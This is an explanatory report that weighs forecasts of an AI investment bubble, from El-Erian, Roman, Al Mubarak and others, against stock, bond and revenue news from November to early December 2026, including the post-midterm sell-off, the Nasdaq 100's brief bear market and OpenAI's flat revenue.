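El-Erian called AI a "rational bubble" because he thought the winners would be worth so much that it made sense for investors to put too much money into AI, even though many would lose what they put in. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will 'end in tears'* that El-Erian also expected some "credit accidents", since lenders had taken risks they didn't fully understand. El-Erian compared these accidents to cockroaches, which are unpleasant and come in groups, rather than termites, which eat away at the building.

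Events over the next year fit this description fairly well. Intel's shares lost 57% between June and early November 2026, MarketWatch reported, and bonds for the Oracle data centre in Michigan fell to about 88 cents on the dollar. The financial system kept working. But the bonds had not defaulted, so most of the credit accidents El-Erian expected in AI had yet to happen, if they were going to. His warning is still easier to test than Roman's, because a banking crisis that began with AI loans would prove him wrong.

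### From 4 November to 4 December 2026

The S&P 500 rose 1.6% to 7,688.62 the day after the summit's main session (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The Democrats had won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, oil had fallen sharply, and investors seemed to welcome a divided government.

The next day it fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Many voters had backed limits on data centres, and investors feared newly elected Democratic governors would halt construction. CoreWeave and other specialists were especially exposed because they depend on getting new sites approved.

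The worst week ended on Friday 20 November, two days after Anthropic priced its shares. The S&P 500 fell 3.7% that day to 6,910.39, its seventh daily loss in a row. *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 17.1% over the week, its worst since 2001. During Friday's trading, the Nasdaq 100 entered a bear market, a fall of at least 20% from a recent high. It was 20% down again the following Wednesday, by which time investors had lost more than $8.5 trillion since October, according to *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The index recovered somewhat before the close on both days.

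Shares then rebounded. Troise (2026) reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* that the week to 27 November was Wall Street's best in more than a year. Even so, with one trading day left in the month, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

These losses were not really the trouble Roman had described. Reuters attributed them mainly to fears of tougher AI regulation after the election and to expectations that interest rates would stay high. His list of triggers included rates but not American politics. Oil prices fell over the month, and the eurozone had no crisis. Nvidia's shares also swung sharply when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and soon returned, which had little to do with whether lenders can keep up with AI's financing needs.

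Roman's subject was financing, which looked much calmer in November. AI companies sold $80 billion of debt that month, and Anthropic completed its record share sale while technology shares were falling. The extra yield on data-centre bonds had narrowed by 10 November, before the worst of the share sell-off. By the start of December, though, those bonds had been losing value along with AI shares, leaving some lenders with losses.

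News about OpenAI on 4 December was more relevant to Connaughton's question about returns. The company ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). To justify OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, its revenue would need to grow at least 52% a year, or about 7% every two months. Two flat months after a disappointing model release are too few to establish a trend, especially at a company whose revenue had almost tripled in a year, but two flat quarters would make the valuation very hard to defend.

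Investors reacted by selling AI stocks. CoreWeave fell 12%, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% even though most of its stocks rose, so investors were judging AI rather than the economy in general.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, gave a gentler forecast. At a conference on 16 November he agreed that an AI winter was coming, but said, "It could be a nice pleasant winter." Stanciuc (2026), in *Mubadala CEO tells Semafor the AI boom is due for a reset*, reported that Al Mubarak saw a shortage of computing power as the main problem and was content with companies' access to capital. Roman expected the trouble to come from capital. Mubadala has backed OpenAI and Anthropic through MGX, so it would much prefer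 a mild reset. Al Mubarak gave no date either, but his forecast does limit how severe the downturn could be, so a crash of 40% would prove him wrong.

A month is too short to test any of these views. When the S&P 500 was at 6,910 on 20 November, a crash might have seemed to be under way. A week later the index had risen to 7,298, and the drop might have seemed a false alarm. On 4 December it closed at 7,297, about 4% lower than on the day Roman and Connaughton spoke. Markets often move that much in a month for no lasting reason.

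The spending behind the boom is also slow to change. Timna Tanners, a Wells Fargo analyst, said in early November that companies would find it hard to alter data-centre projects already under way, so "you're really looking at 2028", Thoelcke reported. Skanda Amarnath predicted on a Bloomberg podcast that once AI spending cooled, it would stop abruptly: "It's on or off." If both are right, the spending could look healthy until shortly before it collapsed. Most of the borrowing that worried Roman had not yet happened, and the companies that take it on will mostly have to refinance it years later.
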